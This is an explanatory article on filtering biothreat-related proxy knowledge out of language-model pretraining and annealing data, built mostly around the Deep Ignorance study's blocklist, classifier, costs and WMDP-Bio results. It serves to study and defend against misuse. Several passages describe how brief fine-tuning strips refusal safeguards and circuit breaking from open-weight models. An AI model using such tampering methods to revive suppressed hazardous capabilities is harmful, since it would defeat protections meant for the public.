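# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the annealing and mid-training data of language models

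## Why a filter on the main training corpus may not be enough

Data filtering means removing selected documents from a language model's training text before training starts. Developers routinely remove spam and duplicates this way. Some now also filter for safety, removing documents on subjects such as modifying dangerous viruses, because they expect a model that never saw the material to be of little help to someone who wants to misuse it.

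Developers now usually train a model first on a huge, varied web corpus and then on a much smaller selection of text that is rich in scientific papers, reference works, and questions with answers. Filtering only the web corpus leaves the smaller selection untouched, and technical biology tends to concentrate there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered both in *Deep Ignorance*, which supplies much of the public evidence on the problem.

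### Training in stages

Training a language model adjusts its billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each shift.

In the pretraining stage, the first and longest, the learning rate climbs quickly to a peak and then declines. A common choice is to let it follow half a cosine wave. Leaving the short climb aside, the rate after *t* of *T* steps is then

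η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

which keeps it near the peak early on, drops it fastest around the middle and flattens out at the end. For a real case, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the weights. Their 7-billion-parameter model passed through about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate of a tenth of that. At the end of pretraining, in other words, each batch of text was still moving the weights by a noticeable amount.

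*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines annealing, which many developers call "mid-training", as further training on a smaller, higher-quality data mixture under a decaying learning rate, between pretraining and the later work that turns a model into an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues let the rate fall to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ over 500 billion tokens of pretraining, reset it, and then lowered it to zero over 50 billion tokens of annealing. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a different schedule, in which the rate holds at a plateau during pretraining and drops rapidly to almost zero during annealing. Under either schedule, the curated text is the last data the model trains on before that later work, as the learning rate falls to zero or close to it.

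Developers have two main reasons for the extra stage. The first is that smaller training steps work better late in pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the weights are by then near a good solution, so large steps risk moving them away from it, while smaller steps let them settle and damp the random noise in each update. The second is that web text is broad but noisy and good text is scarce, so it makes sense to use the good text when the model will learn the most from it. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers commonly introduce high-quality data during the fast part of the learning-rate decay.

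Mid-training is also short. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it took about a day and a half of the roughly 47 days needed to produce the finished base model. A developer therefore has time to try many candidate mixes, as Ettinger and colleagues did. In their standard trial, they annealed one model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Sources that raised scores on standard tests could go forward to full-length trials of the whole mix.

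### What the annealing mix brings in

Olmo 3's annealing mix is unusually well documented, and other developers have adopted it, though *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) is a newer model in the same family. The table compares the mix with the one O'Brien and colleagues used, by share of tokens.

| Kind of text | Olmo 3 (100 billion tokens) | Deep Ignorance (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 22.5% | 50.0% |
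| Science-heavy web crawl | 5.0% | none |
| Scientific papers and PDFs | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Wikipedia articles | none | 7.4% |
| Questions with answers, instructions with responses | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | none |
| Code | 20.0% | none |
| Worked-out reasoning | 8.3% | none |

The question-and-answer text in Olmo 3 includes reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages and multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions on academic subjects. Both mixes draw on Flan, a large collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions.

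Developers include these sources because they improve test scores. In trials by Ettinger and colleagues, the science-heavy crawl added about two points each on science questions, other multiple-choice questions, and mathematics. The Reddit questions added about three points on MMLU, a widely used exam that covers 57 subjects. When the team annealed a model on a mix that replaced question-and-answer and instruction data with more mathematics, code and reasoning, the average on the science questions was lower, at 62.5 compared with 66.4 for the final mix.

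Two of the five tests in that science average, MedQA and MedMCQA, are medical exams. A source that teaches a model more about infection, immunity and pathogens will tend to raise scores on such exams, and so will tend to be included in the mix. The procedure does not separate the virology a medical student needs from the virology that would worry a biosecurity expert, and both appear in the same journals and often in the same papers.

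Figures from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hazardous material was more concentrated in the annealing mix than in the pretraining corpus, though the size of the difference depends on how documents are counted. A search for documents with two or more technical terms from a list flagged similar shares of each, 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents, but it also caught a good deal of harmless text, such as news stories about the economic effects of COVID-19. The team also trained a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. In one configuration, they removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above one half. This took out 0.94% of the pretraining documents and about twice that share, 2.02%, of the annealing documents. These shares imply roughly 1.8 million flagged documents in the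 annealing mix and 3.9 million in the pretraining corpus, which has ten times as many tokens. Documents in the annealing mix are shorter on average, so the difference in concentration may be smaller when measured in tokens.

Most documents the filters removed from the annealing mix were scientific papers or web pages. A random sample of the removals included an abstract on gene regulation in hepatitis B patients and, from the instruction dataset Flan, an exercise in summarising an article about Ebola and other deadly viruses. The sample looks fairly innocuous, and O'Brien and colleagues think their filters had a high rate of false alarms. Still, it shows how biology of this kind enters the mix, including through an instruction dataset that few people would think to check for virology.

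Curated datasets can contain material that their users did not intend to include. Ettinger and colleagues found a different kind of unwanted text in their mid-training data: questions from the tests they planned to use. Much of it was in well-known datasets such as Flan, and in many cases an entire test or validation set was present. Unwanted text can also spread when other developers reuse a mix. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate 16-billion-parameter model whose developers based their own mid-training on the Olmo 3 mix, changing only a few science and reasoning subsets.

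The annealing mix in the *Deep Ignorance* study was probably harder to filter than most. O'Brien and colleagues modelled it on the one in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, which combined web pages with academic papers, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Flan. They then raised the share of science so that their unfiltered comparison model would score well on a test of biothreat-related biology, since otherwise a filter would have had little to remove. A developer whose annealing mix is mostly mathematics and code would face a smaller problem, though Olmo 3 was still trained on about 5 billion tokens of scientific PDFs at this stage. A later stage, which trained Olmo 3 to handle long documents, used many more of those PDFs, so a thorough filter would have to cover that stage too.

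### Open weights and tampering

The interest in filtering comes largely from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and withdraw a model that proves unsafe. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies or control how people use them. Text models with their safeguards removed are already widespread, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*.

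The usual safeguard inside a model is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning (a short round of further training on chosen text) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. This is the basic form of tampering, which covers any change to a released model's weights or internal activations that brings out a capability the developer meant to suppress. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist tampering, but O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid the ones that existed before their study. In some cases, ordinary fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material also removes the safeguard,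 so a well-meaning user can remove it by accident.

The intuition behind filtering, as described in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, which accompanied the paper, is that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses. Fine-tuning cannot revive knowledge the model never acquired, so an attacker has to supply it, either by collecting suitable documents and training the model on them or by putting the information in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore claims only resistance for its filtered models and does not expect them to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

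Filtering's advantage over refusal training depends on the knowledge being absent from the model. If a developer filters the web corpus and then anneals on unfiltered papers, the model may learn some of the filtered knowledge in the last tenth of its training. An attacker could then try to revive that knowledge, and filtering would lose some of its advantage. It is hard to predict whether a few billion tokens of papers would restore most of the missing knowledge or only a little. That depends on how many times a model must see a fact to retain it, and on whether text seen late in training has a stronger effect.

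### Proxy knowledge and the *Deep Ignorance* study

Nobody can responsibly publish a test of how well a model knows how to build a biological weapon, so researchers work with proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is related to biothreats but harmless enough to study in the open. The standard measure is WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. It covers areas such as virology, reverse genetics and viral vectors. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The test comes with a set of 24,453 papers labelled as containing proxy knowledge, and a larger set on general biology. Because the material is harmless, O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their methods and results, but its harmlessness also limits what they can show about real danger. WMDP-Bio tests recall of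 facts, whereas a real attack would also require practical skill and planning, and a filter that works on the proxy may do better or worse on information that is truly hazardous.

*Deep Ignorance* is a joint paper by EleutherAI (a non-profit research group that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford. It first appeared in August 2025, was revised in February 2026, and was presented that year at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same architecture and number of tokens, so that they could trace differences in what the models knew to the filtering. Several companies had by then mentioned that they filter pretraining data for safety, but according to the paper, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was,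 or how they had checked the effect. The team filtered the annealing mix as well as the web corpus. If they had filtered only the web corpus, more than 11 billion tokens of academic papers in the annealing mix would have reached the models unscreened.

In the study, every filtered model that completed both training stages had some filtering in each, so no finished model directly shows what happens when a developer filters the main corpus but not the annealing data. The effect of the annealing stage has to be inferred from comparisons between stronger and weaker filters, and from other research on what models retain from late training. This raises the question of how much unwanted biology knowledge the models acquire despite the filters, and how much of it comes from the annealing data. It also raises the question of which attacks were used to test the filtered models' claimed resistance to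 tampering, how much data those attacks used, and what score counted as a success for the attacker.

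## How Deep Ignorance filtered both of its training corpora

The study's two corpora hold about 500 million documents, too many for a large language model to read at a reasonable cost, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-step filter. A blocklist searches every document for technical terms and clears about nine in ten. A small classifier then scores the flagged documents, and the filter removes those that score above a chosen threshold. For a stricter filter, the team left out the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. They preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones.

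### The blocklist

Both steps depend on labelled examples, which Deep Ignorance took from the papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. The papers marked as proxy knowledge include the sources for the test's questions. The collection also includes 66,360 general biology papers for contrast.

O'Brien and colleagues set some of the labelled papers aside for testing and used 15,231 of the proxy papers to build the list. They gave each one to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing, skipping words that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". The same model then checked each term in isolation for relevance to biological risk. The team also counted each term's occurrences across the proxy and general biology papers, and kept the term only if at least 40% of them were in the proxy papers. They chose 40%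 after trying several values on held-out documents. The final list has 6,178 terms.

Many of the terms are narrow, but some are broad. The list includes "bioinformatics", for example, a field in which much of the research is unrelated to pathogens. A single broad term is weak evidence that a document is hazardous, so the filter flags only documents that contain at least two terms from the list. Matching fixed strings needs only ordinary processors and is easy to split across many machines.

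On held-out WMDP papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had a recall of 98.02% (the share of relevant documents that it flagged) and a precision of 58.28% (the share of flagged documents that were relevant). It missed about 200 of 9,800 proxy documents and wrongly flagged about 6,900 of 12,900 others. Most of those 12,900 were also about biology, which makes this a hard test of precision.

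When the team added web documents to the test, precision fell to 44.02%, while recall barely changed, at 98.21%. However, the team had drawn those documents from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The 98% therefore measures recall only on scientific papers from the same collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, and on rewrites of those papers. Recall on real forum posts, news articles or lecture notes could be lower.

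### The classifier

Most of the web pages that the blocklist flags are harmless. Deep Ignorance used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 of them, with instructions to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge and to favor that label for technical text about COVID. Even so, the model gave that label to only about 11%. Removing every flagged page therefore discards roughly eight harmless pages for each relevant one, if Llama's labels are right and the 75,000 pages were typical.

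Running Llama on all the flagged documents would have been expensive, so the team trained a much smaller model, ModernBERT-Large, to make the same classification. It outputs a probability for each document rather than text.

The training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them labelled as proxy knowledge. Its core was the WMDP papers. A web corpus can contain the same knowledge in other forms, and a classifier trained only on journal articles might miss it in a lecture transcript, so the team had a Llama model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. The model did the same for some of the general biology papers. To include ordinary web text, the team added most of the web pages that Llama had labelled. Documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law served as further examples of text to keep.

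ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at once, so Deep Ignorance split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A long document therefore has more chances to be removed than a short one, even if only a small part of it is relevant.

Deep Ignorance set the weak filter's threshold at 0.0105, so a flagged document stays in only if the classifier puts the probability of proxy knowledge at about 1% or less. The team chose a value that removed about 5% of the annealing mix, without studying how many errors each threshold would produce. They did little further tuning because they did not want to fit the filter too closely to their tests. A score of 0.01 may not correspond to a true probability of 1%, but the threshold is still strict. The paper reports precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier.

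### What the filtering cost

To put the cost of filtering in proportion, O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train one model as

C = 8.32 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and D the number of training tokens (550 billion). This gives about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The usual rule of thumb has 6 in place of 8.32. The team's figure was higher mainly because they saved memory by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

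The most compute-intensive version of the filter, which runs the classifier in both stages, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training computation. The weak filter took 0.61%, because it uses the blocklist alone on the pretraining corpus. Neither figure includes the blocklist search, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation by comparison.

Rewriting papers, labelling documents with Llama and training the classifier took about 70% of the filtering compute, which totalled 0.83% of training compute. Running the classifier over the flagged annealing documents took 7.77 × 10¹⁸ operations, around 0.025% of the compute used to train a model. A developer who has already built a classifier for the web corpus can therefore extend it to the annealing mix with almost no extra compute, so saving compute is a poor reason to leave that stage unfiltered.

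Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. But a developer only has to filter a corpus once and can then train any number of models on it.

These estimates also leave out the cost of the labelled papers. The WMDP paper reports spending of more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover other hazards as well as biology. To filter for a subject that has no such collection, a developer would have to pay for one or make do with labels from a language model.

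### The two corpora

For pretraining, Deep Ignorance used 500 billion tokens, or about 410 million documents, from a deduplicated version of DCLM. DCLM is a collection of English-language web pages that its makers had already screened for quality.

The annealing mix has 50 billion tokens in about 89 million documents. Its web half also comes from DCLM, but from pages the models had not seen during pretraining.

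| Source | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Documents (millions) | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages | 25.00 | 20.5 | 1,220 |
| pes2o | Scientific papers from Semantic Scholar | 11.45 | 31.1 | 370 |
| Flan | Language tasks written as instructions | 8.43 | 28.6 | 290 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 3.68 | 6.2 | 600 |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers from online forums | 1.41 | 2.5 | 570 |
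| Camel | Questions and answers on biology, chemistry and physics | 0.03 | 0.06 | 500 |

The largest source by number of documents is pes2o, although it supplies less than a quarter of the tokens. Its average document is 370 tokens long, which is closer to the length of an abstract than a full paper. Both pes2o documents that the team printed as examples of removed text are abstracts.

The team added extra scientific text to the mix to raise the unfiltered baseline's score on WMDP-Bio. They also included Flan and the other instruction-style text to get the models used to the tests' question format. Otherwise, a model might have scored low only because it did not understand the format.

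### How much the filters removed

The table gives the share of documents that three versions of the filter removed from each corpus, and approximate document counts calculated from those shares.

| Filter | Removed from the pretraining corpus | Removed from the annealing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (34.5 million), blocklist alone | 9.36% (8.3 million), blocklist alone |
| Weak | 8.42% (34.5 million), blocklist alone | 4.96% (4.4 million), classifier at 0.0105 |
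| Extra-weak | 0.94% (3.9 million), classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% (1.8 million), classifier at 0.5 |

The weak filter is weaker than the strong one only in the annealing stage. For other models, the team applied the classifier at the low threshold to the pretraining corpus as well.

The extra-weak filter removes only documents that the classifier rates as more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, so its figures are the most useful for estimating where that knowledge was before filtering. The annealing stage accounts for 9% of the training tokens but contained about a third of the documents this filter removed, 1.8 million out of about 5.7 million. Applying the filter only to the web corpus would have left that third in the training data.

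The filtering results for the two corpora differed only when the classifier checked the documents the blocklist had flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, it confirmed about 11% of the flagged pretraining documents and 22% of the flagged annealing documents. Many of the flagged web pages mention a virus only in passing, while the flagged abstracts in the annealing data are more often about one.

The annealing stage accounts for a third of the removed documents but probably a smaller share of the removed text, because annealing documents average about 560 tokens and pretraining documents about 1,220. If the removed documents were of average length for their corpus, they would contain about 4.7 billion tokens of pretraining text and 1 billion tokens of annealing text. The annealing stage's share would be about 18%, still twice its share of all the training tokens. The real figure could be higher or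 lower, since the paper does not give the removals in tokens and the classifier's treatment of chunks makes it more likely to remove long documents.

The classifier's error rate may also differ between the two corpora. In its training set, about 11% of the web pages had the proxy label, compared with 44% of the papers and rewritten papers. A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat the style of a journal article as evidence of hazardous content. It would then flag a harmless abstract more readily than a web page with the same content, and the annealing mix would look more hazardous than it was.

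### What the removed documents contained

O'Brien and colleagues read a handful of the removed annealing documents from each source and printed two random examples per source, all of which the weak filter had removed. The sample is far too small to give error rates, but it shows the kinds of mistakes the filter made.

The filter typically removed papers on medicine, public health and virology from pes2o. One of the printed examples reviews the evidence that infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The filter was built to find technical discussions of infectious agents like this one, but it is hard to see how this text would help anyone cause harm.

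Among the DCLM pages, scientific articles were a common source of likely proxy knowledge, and the usual false positives were texts about the COVID-19 pandemic. The two examples are a news story about oil prices after the Omicron variant appeared and a summary of research on why mice reject lung transplants. Both steps of the filter, the blocklist and the classifier, flagged the news story. This is predictable with a threshold near 1%, and perhaps also because Llama was told to lean towards the proxy label for technical text about COVID.

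The filter also removed Wikipedia articles, including one about combining antibiotics against resistant bacteria, which is close to the subject, and one about a Texas college basketball tournament that the organisers cancelled because of the pandemic, which is not.

Most of the StackExchange removals that the team examined were probably mistakes. They included a question about a technical problem in single-cell RNA sequencing and another about protecting a computer program from reverse engineering. The strong and weak filters also disagreed most on StackExchange. The classifier upheld most of the blocklist's flags in pes2o and DCLM but cleared a large share of those in StackExchange. Forum posts about programming and data analysis share some vocabulary with laboratory biology, and the classifier was evidently better than a word search at telling them apart, though still far from perfect.

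Flan posed a different problem because it contains many translation exercises, and the team had trained the classifier only on English text. The filter removed one document containing sentences to be translated into French, including one about centres that monitor drought. If the classifier scores French text unreliably, it could also miss passages it should remove. The team's examples don't show such mistakes because they come only from removed documents.

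The team thought that most of the documents removed from Camel did contain biology related to their target. The printed examples are a question about modifying amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria and another about proteins in prostate cancer, which seems far from biological weapons.

A later experiment, reported in the 2026 version of the paper, gives some indirect evidence of how much relevant knowledge the removed text held. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the 80,000 annealing documents with the highest classifier scores or the labelled WMDP papers, using 150 million tokens in each case. The WMDP papers, which experts had chosen, raised WMDP-Bio scores noticeably more, especially on the cloze subset, so the annealing documents were a weaker source of the tested knowledge. Some of this gap is expected, because the question writers had worked from the same collection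 of papers. The team also notes that the 80,000 documents are a small part of what the filter removed, and that the gap would probably shrink for someone who had all of it.

### Accuracy on the real corpora

O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist's accuracy only on the labelled test documents. They did not measure either step's accuracy on the pretraining corpus or annealing mix, because that would have required labelling a great many documents by hand. They argue instead that recall must have been good enough, since the filtered models scored close to random guessing on WMDP-Bio.

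That argument is reasonable for this test, but the filter had an advantage because the test questions, the blocklist terms and the core of the classifier's training set all come from the same collection of papers. A filter built this way should be especially good at removing the facts that WMDP-Bio tests. It could still miss a good deal of related knowledge in areas the collection covers thinly, and the scores would not show it.

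Experts could directly check how much the filter missed by reading a few thousand documents drawn at random from those it kept, with extra weight given to papers and other likely sources. Relevant documents are rare, so the estimate would be rough, but it would put some limit on the amount missed. Outsiders would find it harder to audit the removals, because the Deep Ignorance team released the filtering code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

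In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised how little harm false positives did. Removing around a tenth of the training data had little effect on scores in general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They think developers should worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much. This is probably true for a general-purpose model, but losing so many papers on immunology and infectious disease would matter more for a model meant to help with vaccine research.

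### Refilling the annealing mix

The team wanted every model to train on 550 billion tokens, so they had to make up for the text that the filters removed. Filtered models went through their data slightly more than once, so they saw some documents twice. To keep the proportion of scientific text in the weakly filtered annealing mix about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

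The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents. The classifier confirmed 4.96% and cleared the other 4.40%, or about 3.9 million documents. If the team replaced the removed documents one for one, the refill added another 4.4 million of the kind the classifier had cleared. The paper does not specify whether these were new documents or further copies of ones already in the mix. Either way, about 9% of the finished mix would again be documents with at least two blocklist terms, while the mix made with the strong filter contained none.

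Proxy knowledge could leak through the cleared documents, because they tend to deal with subjects close to the target and include any relevant document that the blocklist flagged and the classifier then missed. If, for illustration, 1% of the cleared documents contained proxy knowledge, the original 3.9 million would bring 39,000 such documents into the annealing stage, and the refill would add 44,000 more or repeat the ones already there. That is several times the number of papers in the labelled proxy set, although many of the documents might contain only a relevant sentence or two. Some knowledge could also get in even if the classifier made no mistakes, since an ordinary immunology paper can explain a mechanism that helps with a WMDP-Bio question.

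The low threshold should keep such misses down, because a document qualified for the refill only if every part of it scored at or below 0.0105. The true miss rate could be well under 1%, but determining it would require measuring the classifier's errors on the annealing mix. The refill also makes it harder to compare the strong and weak filters, because their annealing mixes differ in both what the team removed and what it added. If a model trained with the weak filter scores higher on WMDP-Bio, the extra knowledge could have come from documents the classifier left in place or from documents the team added.

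## What five combinations of filters left in the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data, one for each pairing of two pretraining filters with two annealing filters. All four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio. In one version of the test they did no better than guessing, but in another they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Any estimate of how much knowledge got through the filters therefore depends heavily on how the questions are posed.

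### Two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, perhaps because question writers add qualifications to the correct answer and leave the wrong ones short. Their unfiltered model scored 52.79% on the full test, only about seven points higher, so a raw score is a poor measure of what a model knows.

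To find the questions with this kind of flaw, the team gave three larger open-weight models the four answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The team dropped those questions, and the other 868 form the robust multiple-choice subset.

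Some shortcuts remained after this procedure because a question was dropped only if all three models got it right. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions from each model's correct answers leaves Llama 3.3 with about 33.5% correct on the rest without seeing the questions, Llama 4 Scout with about 28.7% and OLMo 2 with about 26.8%. The realistic floor for a model that is good at tests but has no useful knowledge may therefore be a few points above 25%.

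The procedure also dropped some questions that do test knowledge. One asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. Only one of its options is a true statement about that enzyme, so a virologist could choose it without reading the question. On the dropped questions alone, the unfiltered model scored 73.33%, while the models trained with the strong and weak filters scored 49.14% and 56.79%. Filtering should have made little difference if answer length were all that mattered.

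For the cloze subset, the team took a different approach and never showed the model the options together. The model reads the question, and the team calculates how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Longer answers are almost always less probable, because every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so the team corrected for length. With |a| as the length of answer *a* and *q* as the question, the score is

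s(a) = log P(a | q) / |a|,

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as one with "Both A and C" among its options. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 of these, which left 1,076. The team drew the cloze subset from the full test, so it includes many of the questions that they dropped from the robust subset.

### The scores

The table gives the results on both subsets. "Blocklist" means that the filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, and "classifier" means the two-step filter at its low threshold.

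| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust multiple-choice | Cloze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% |
| Blocklist | Classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% |
| Classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% |

One way to express leakage is as the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that a filtered model keeps:

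L = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25).

On the multiple-choice subset, the model trained with the strong filter keeps about 58% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score, (35.37 − 25) / (42.97 − 25). The weak filter leaves 50%, using the classifier in both stages leaves 57%, and using it only in pretraining leaves 65%. On the cloze subset, the strong filter's score is slightly below chance, so nothing measurable remains, and the other three models keep 16%, 7% and 2%.

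These percentages are rough. A score *p* on *n* questions has a sampling error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.6 points for the filtered models on the multiple-choice subset and 1.3 on the cloze subset. The strong filter's 58% could easily be off by 10 points either way. All four cloze scores are within about one and a half sampling errors of 25%, which fits the team's description of them as random-chance performance.

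The team also released a model that used the extra-weak filter in both stages, but the paper does not include its results. The information page for the unfiltered model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the extra-weak model's scores as 38.02% on multiple choice and 29.37% on cloze. By the same formula, it kept 72% and 39% of the unfiltered model's above-chance scores. The extra-weak filter removed far fewer documents than the others but still eliminated most of the above-chance cloze score. It left clearly more of the tested knowledge in the model than the stricter filters did, so some of that knowledge evidently came from documents that the classifier rated as unlikely to contain it.

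### Which test is closer to the truth

The multiple-choice scores could overstate the effect of filtering, because the filters removed some question-and-answer text and a model with less practice at multiple-choice questions might score lower without knowing any less. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models further training on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice practice material, about 36 million tokens, which they had first filtered with the blocklist. The unfiltered model gained 2.07 points on the robust subset and the filtered one 1.96. Since the gap between them hardly changed, the filtered model's lower score probably reflects missing knowledge. The team attributes the nearly unchanged gap to Flan, which had already given both models plenty of practice.

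This check cannot show whether a model that knows almost none of the tested material could still score 35%, but it might. A model that can rule out one implausible option and then guesses among the other three will score 33%, and general biology from textbooks may often be enough for that. The remaining shortcuts could also raise its score. If the floor were 30% instead of 25%, the strong filter's leakage would fall from 58% to 41%. With a floor of 33.5%, which is Llama 3.3's score without the questions, it would fall to 20%. Testing the filtered models themselves on the options without the questions would give a fairer floor.

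A second test by O'Brien and colleagues also suggests that the 35% on WMDP-Bio is too high. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from abstracts of the labelled WMDP papers, and instructed it to avoid making the correct answer the longest. In their blog post, they report that the filtered model scored close to random chance on these questions when it had to answer from memory. Because this test was also multiple-choice, the format alone doesn't explain the 35%.

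O'Brien and colleagues also scored six other open models on the same two subsets. These models scored 41% to 68% as many points above chance on cloze as on multiple choice, and the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 63% as many. If the strong-filter model's 10 points above chance on multiple choice came from the same kind of knowledge, it would be expected to score about 29% to 32% on cloze. It scored 24.44%. The relationship may not be proportional at low scores, but the gap suggests that much of the model's remaining above-chance score on multiple choice comes from elimination and shortcuts.

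However, the cloze test can miss knowledge. A model may pick the right answer from four options but assign a low probability to its exact wording. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 52.42% on the robust multiple-choice subset, more than nine points above the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, but its cloze score of 36.15% was about the same as that model's. A filtered model that scores 25% on the cloze test may therefore still have partial knowledge.

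The cloze result probably better indicates whether a filtered model could supply the tested facts unaided, while the multiple-choice result is closer to an upper limit on what it retained. If so, the filters kept out most of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, though probably not all of it.

A question-and-answer test can't distinguish a model that never learned something from one that learned it but can't currently express it. When the team applied circuit breaking, combined with a form of adversarial training, to the unfiltered model, its scores fell to 27.42% on multiple choice and 24.44% on cloze. The cloze score is identical to that of the model trained with the strong filter, but the circuit-broken model had learned the material and quickly regained it under fine-tuning.

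### What the annealing filter changed

One direct way to examine the annealing stage is to compare models in the grid that differ only in their annealing filter. Switching that filter from the blocklist to the more lenient classifier raised the average WMDP-Bio score by 0.48 points when pretraining used the blocklist, and lowered it by 0.47 points when pretraining used the classifier.

Both differences are far too small to interpret. The sampling error on the difference between two of these averages is roughly 1.5 points if the errors are independent. The team also trained only one model for each combination, and a second run with the documents in a different random order could give a somewhat different score. Scoring the same model again can also change its score by this much. The unfiltered model's multiple-choice score appears in different parts of the paper as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%,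 and the strong filter's as 35.37% and 34.68%.

The lenient annealing filter lowered the multiple-choice score by 1.38 points with one pretraining filter and 1.50 with the other, but it raised the cloze score by 2.33 and 0.55 points respectively. The rise in the cloze score is within the range of chance, but if the cloze subset is the better test of memorised facts, it could be a sign that some knowledge came in through the documents the classifier had cleared.

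The difference was larger on the 405 questions that the team dropped from the robust subset, where the weak-filter model scored 7.65 points higher than the strong-filter model. This is about twice the sampling error, so it may be real. But it is weak evidence, partly because the strong filter's figures in that comparison are inconsistent by about eight questions, which could account for two of the points. The weak-filter model may also have been better at spotting shortcuts.

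Even if this comparison were precise, it would provide little evidence about the effect of leaving the annealing mix unfiltered. The classifier's threshold was so low that switching between the two annealing filters only tests the effect of borderline documents and of the text that replaced the removed documents.

Scores from before the annealing stage are more informative. The paper leaves them out, but the team released the models from the end of pretraining, and EleutherAI lists their results. The table shows each model's score at that point and how many percentage points it changed during annealing.

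| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple-choice before annealing | Change | Cloze before annealing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.25% | +4.72 | 36.06% | +0.28 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 33.29% | +2.08 | 25.65% | −1.21 |
| Blocklist | Classifier | 33.29% | +0.70 | 25.65% | +1.12 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 33.53% | +1.72 | 24.72% | +1.02 |
| Classifier | Blocklist | 33.53% | +3.22 | 24.72% | +0.47 |

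Before annealing began, the strong-filter model already scored 8.29 points above chance on multiple choice, and annealing raised this to 10.37. Most of the above-chance score therefore came from the filtered web corpus, whether through documents the filter missed, general biology or test-taking skill.

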